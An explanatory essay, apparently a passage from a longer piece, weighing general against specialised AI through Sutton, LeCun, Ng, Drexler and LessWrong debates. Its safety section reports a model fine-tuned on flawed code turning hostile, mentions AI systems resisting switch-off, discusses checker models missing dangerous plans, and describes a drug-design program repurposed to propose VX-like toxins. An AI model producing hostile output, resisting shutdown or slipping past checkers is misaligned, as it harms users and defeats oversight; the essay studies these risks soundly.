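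Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly through massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to copy how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep using more compute.

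People often cite the essay against specialised AI, but Goldfeder and colleagues say they agree with it. They distinguish knowing about a domain from focusing on it. As compute grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their structure, but the system will still benefit from training only on proteins.

This seems a fair reading, because several of Sutton's own examples were specialists. Deep Blue played only chess, and each copy of AlphaZero played a single game. Sutton was writing about general methods, and a general method can produce a narrow model.

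The two views still conflict somewhat, because someone has to decide where one domain ends and another begins, choose the training data and design the tests. These steps all use human knowledge, and a broader model might make them unnecessary, just as o3 removed the need for the selection procedure that engineers designed for o1-ioi.

Sutton doesn't think today's language models follow the essay's advice either. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn by imitating what people have written, whereas an intelligent system should learn from the results of its own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake language models. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, which is closer to what Sutton wants, but the models usually stop learning after release.

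### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is more specific than the bitter lesson, which is about methods. It is the prediction that a large enough network, trained to predict varied enough data, will develop general abilities without anyone designing them. To predict the next word of a physics textbook, a detective story and a computer program, a model has to learn some physics, some psychology and some programming.

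OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, persuaded many people that scaling up generalist models could lead to general capability. A version with 13 billion parameters could add two-digit numbers about half the time, even with examples in the prompt. The full model, with 175 billion parameters, almost always added them correctly. OpenAI had not trained either model specifically for arithmetic.

Different abilities improve at different rates as models grow, and some may need data that hardly exists as text. LeCun argues that text alone can never lead to human-level AI, and IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets out his calculation. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve:

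16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

Measured in bytes, a small child has seen as much data as the largest language models have read, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees is almost identical to what the child saw a moment earlier, while text is much more condensed. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still learn to speak and reason.

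LeCun also objects to relying on text, not to breadth. If he is right, a developer should add video and physical experience to the training data, which would make the model more general. Companies already train on images, audio and video as well as text.

Hassabis partly agrees with him. According to Fortune (2026), both men said at Davos in January 2026 that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis said AI systems were "nowhere near" it. Ten months later, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That is strong evidence against low estimates of language models' mathematical ability, but weak evidence of how well they understand the physical world.

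### Improving general models piece by piece

Even for text, models don't improve through scale alone. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng writes that the first large language models became broad by training on the public web, and that progress became more laborious once developers had used most of it. To make a model good at a particular programming language or a niche in finance, developers may now have to find or generate a lot of data on that subject, remove poor text and duplicates, and rephrase what remains. To teach it to use a web browser, they may have to build many simulated websites for practice.

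Ng contrasts this with people, who see far less text and practise far less but can handle a much wider range of tasks. He doesn't know why, but suggests that people may keep learning from feedback or represent images and sounds better than models do. He still expects rapid progress, because many small improvements add up and models generalise to some extent.

If Ng is right, a general model is partly a collection of specialised efforts in a single network, and scale alone would not produce one. Some companies explicitly build models this way, by training specialists and then combining them. The resources needed would grow with the number of skills, and a developer would have to choose which skills to train, as it would if it built separate specialists.

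Ng's account is weaker evidence against general models as products, because customers don't mind if a model's accounting and chemistry skills took separate projects to build. A model that needs a new project for each skill will take a long time to learn all the skills people have, so the account matters more for forecasts of AGI. AI could shorten that time if it did most of the data work itself.

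### General capability from many services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI was more likely to develop as a growing range of services than as a single agent. Many people had imagined an agent with its own goals that would improve itself until it could do everything. A service does a particular kind of job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources, and it needs no goals beyond that job.

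One of the services would be developing new services. As AI automated more of AI research, the whole collection would improve faster, without any single system having to rewrite itself. Drexler called the result "comprehensive AI services". Together, the services could do any task a general agent could do, even if no single service could do them all.

Drexler also separated the ability to learn, which leads people to call a child intelligent, from competence, which leads them to call an expert intelligent. A collection of a thousand finished specialists has only competence, but it could also learn quickly if an automated service could build a working specialist for any new task within a day. The collection might then count as AGI whether the term means performance or fast learning. Tests of AI agents as researchers suggest that no such service fully exists yet.

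### Whether a single agent would win

Critics reply that integrated agents would outcompete services. Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that can act will beat one that only gives advice. A trading program that must wait for a person to approve each trade, for example, will lose to one that doesn't. Agents can also learn better, because they can choose which experiments to run and which data to collect.

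Richard Ngo, in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), doubts that specialised training can produce an AI that runs a company. A chief executive's decisions may take years to succeed or fail, so a developer could never collect millions of examples. An AI would have to learn broader skills from other tasks and apply them to the job, as people do.

Many jobs also need more than one service. A thousand specialists form 499,500 pairs, and no developer would train a separate system for each pair. If a new drug raises questions of chemistry, patent law and manufacturing, either one system needs knowledge of all three or the specialists have to exchange a great deal of information. Experiments on combining models give this concern some support, because student models that learned two skills from separate teacher models often failed to use them together.

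Drexler's later essay *The Open Agency Model* (2023) describes a system in which some large language models propose plans, others criticise them, and people make the decisions. Each model has a narrow role but can itself be general. Today's agents often divide work this way, and they also call specialist tools such as Lean. Drexler was right that companies would sell AI as services, but one general model often provides many of them.

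### Arguments on LessWrong

People on the LessWrong forum continued the debate in 2025 and 2026. One argument for a single general model is that human specialisation only makes up for human limits. A person can't learn both law and surgery in one career, or copy their knowledge into someone else's head, so people specialise and trade. AI systems can copy parameters exactly. The same model also tends to be among the best at most tasks, and each new general model soon includes the improvements that made a specialist better.

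Some argue that an AI needs different information for each job, such as a company's internal documents and what its customers want. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and one that kept learning from every job might forget what it learned from earlier ones. Supporters of a single model think each job requires little specific information. They point out that people become competent at most jobs within six months to three years, and spend much of that time learning skills a general model would already have.

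One argument against pursuing generality is that nothing would be missing if a set of narrow systems could do everything people hope AGI will do, such as proving theorems, running long projects and doing research. The systems would also need to handle tasks that nobody had listed, but adaptability is itself a specific ability, and a developer could test for it and train it without aiming at generality for its own sake.

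The same discussion compares a system that has 1,000 skills but can't extend them with one that has 100 skills and can use each to learn others nearby. If each skill leads on average to r new ones, and each of those to r more, the second system ends up with

100 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 100/(1 − r)

skills. That is only 200 if r = 0.5, and it reaches 1,000 if r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total keeps growing. Both sides can therefore agree that models transfer some of what they learn and still expect very different futures, because the result depends so heavily on how much they transfer.

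A third argument is that companies could move some of their spending from ever larger general models to specialists, because small fine-tuned models have beaten much larger general models at particular tasks. Its author suggests changing the split from about 90/10 to 60/40, but gives no calculation for either figure and concedes that many of the best small models were trained on the outputs of large ones. If companies stopped improving the large models, the specialists would eventually have no better models to learn from.

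### Whether narrow systems are safer

Some people prefer narrow AI because they think it is safer. A chess engine can't write a fraudulent email because it has never learned about language or people. A narrow system also takes fewer kinds of input, so its developer can test more of what it might do. Drexler argues that a service with a bounded job has no reason to gather resources or resist being switched off.

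Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He thinks developers could still build very useful tools that lack at least one of the three.

Separate systems can also check each other. If three independent checkers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous plans, only 0.1 per cent of those plans will get past all three. If the checkers are copies of the same model, they may miss the same plans, and as many as 10 per cent could get through. The protection depends on the checkers being different, which is more likely with narrow systems trained on different data.

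LeCun's case for specialising doesn't depend on safety. According to The Decoder, he rejects the idea that an intelligent system would want to dominate people, and regards intelligence and the desire for power as separate.

One objection is that people can use a narrow system to do great harm within its domain, even though the system can't decide to attack anyone. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues describe changing a program that normally avoided toxic molecules so that it looked for them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be more poisonous.

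Fine-tuning a general model on a narrow task also doesn't make it safe in the way a chess engine is. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time on selected questions unrelated to code. Most commercial specialists start from general models, so the argument that specialists are safer applies fully only to systems with narrow pretraining or a narrow design.

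A collection of harmless services could become dangerous if someone connected them into an agent with a long-term goal. If general agents are more profitable, a company that builds only narrow systems may lose customers to one that builds general agents. Aguirre accepts this and wants governments to set limits. The safety argument for narrow AI is therefore partly an argument for regulation, and it could be right even if general models are better at almost everything.

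### Where the disagreement is about facts

Hassabis and LeCun agree that people can learn a wide range of tasks, that machines play chess better than people do, and that no finite system can be good at everything. Whether to call people "general" on that basis is a choice of words. Whether a thousand cooperating services would count as one AGI is also largely a choice of words.

The meaning of "AGI" also changes as AI improves. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, according to The Decoder. But he thinks they still can't learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years, according to the same report.

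Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. Goldfeder and colleagues predict that a specialist will beat a general model given equal resources. A developer could test this at large scale by spending the same total compute on one general model and on a set of specialists, then comparing them on each specialist's task. Supporters of scale predict that larger models will need less new data for each new skill, while Ng's account suggests that much of the work still has to be repeated for each one. Companies could settle this by publishing how much data and practice each skill took in successive models.

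The important measurement for Drexler's services is the time from a request for an unfamiliar task to a system that does it well, including all the human work. The same test would suit a general model. A model that could take over an ordinary office job and become competent in a week, without its developer building new training data, would pass the test that Goldfeder and colleagues propose.
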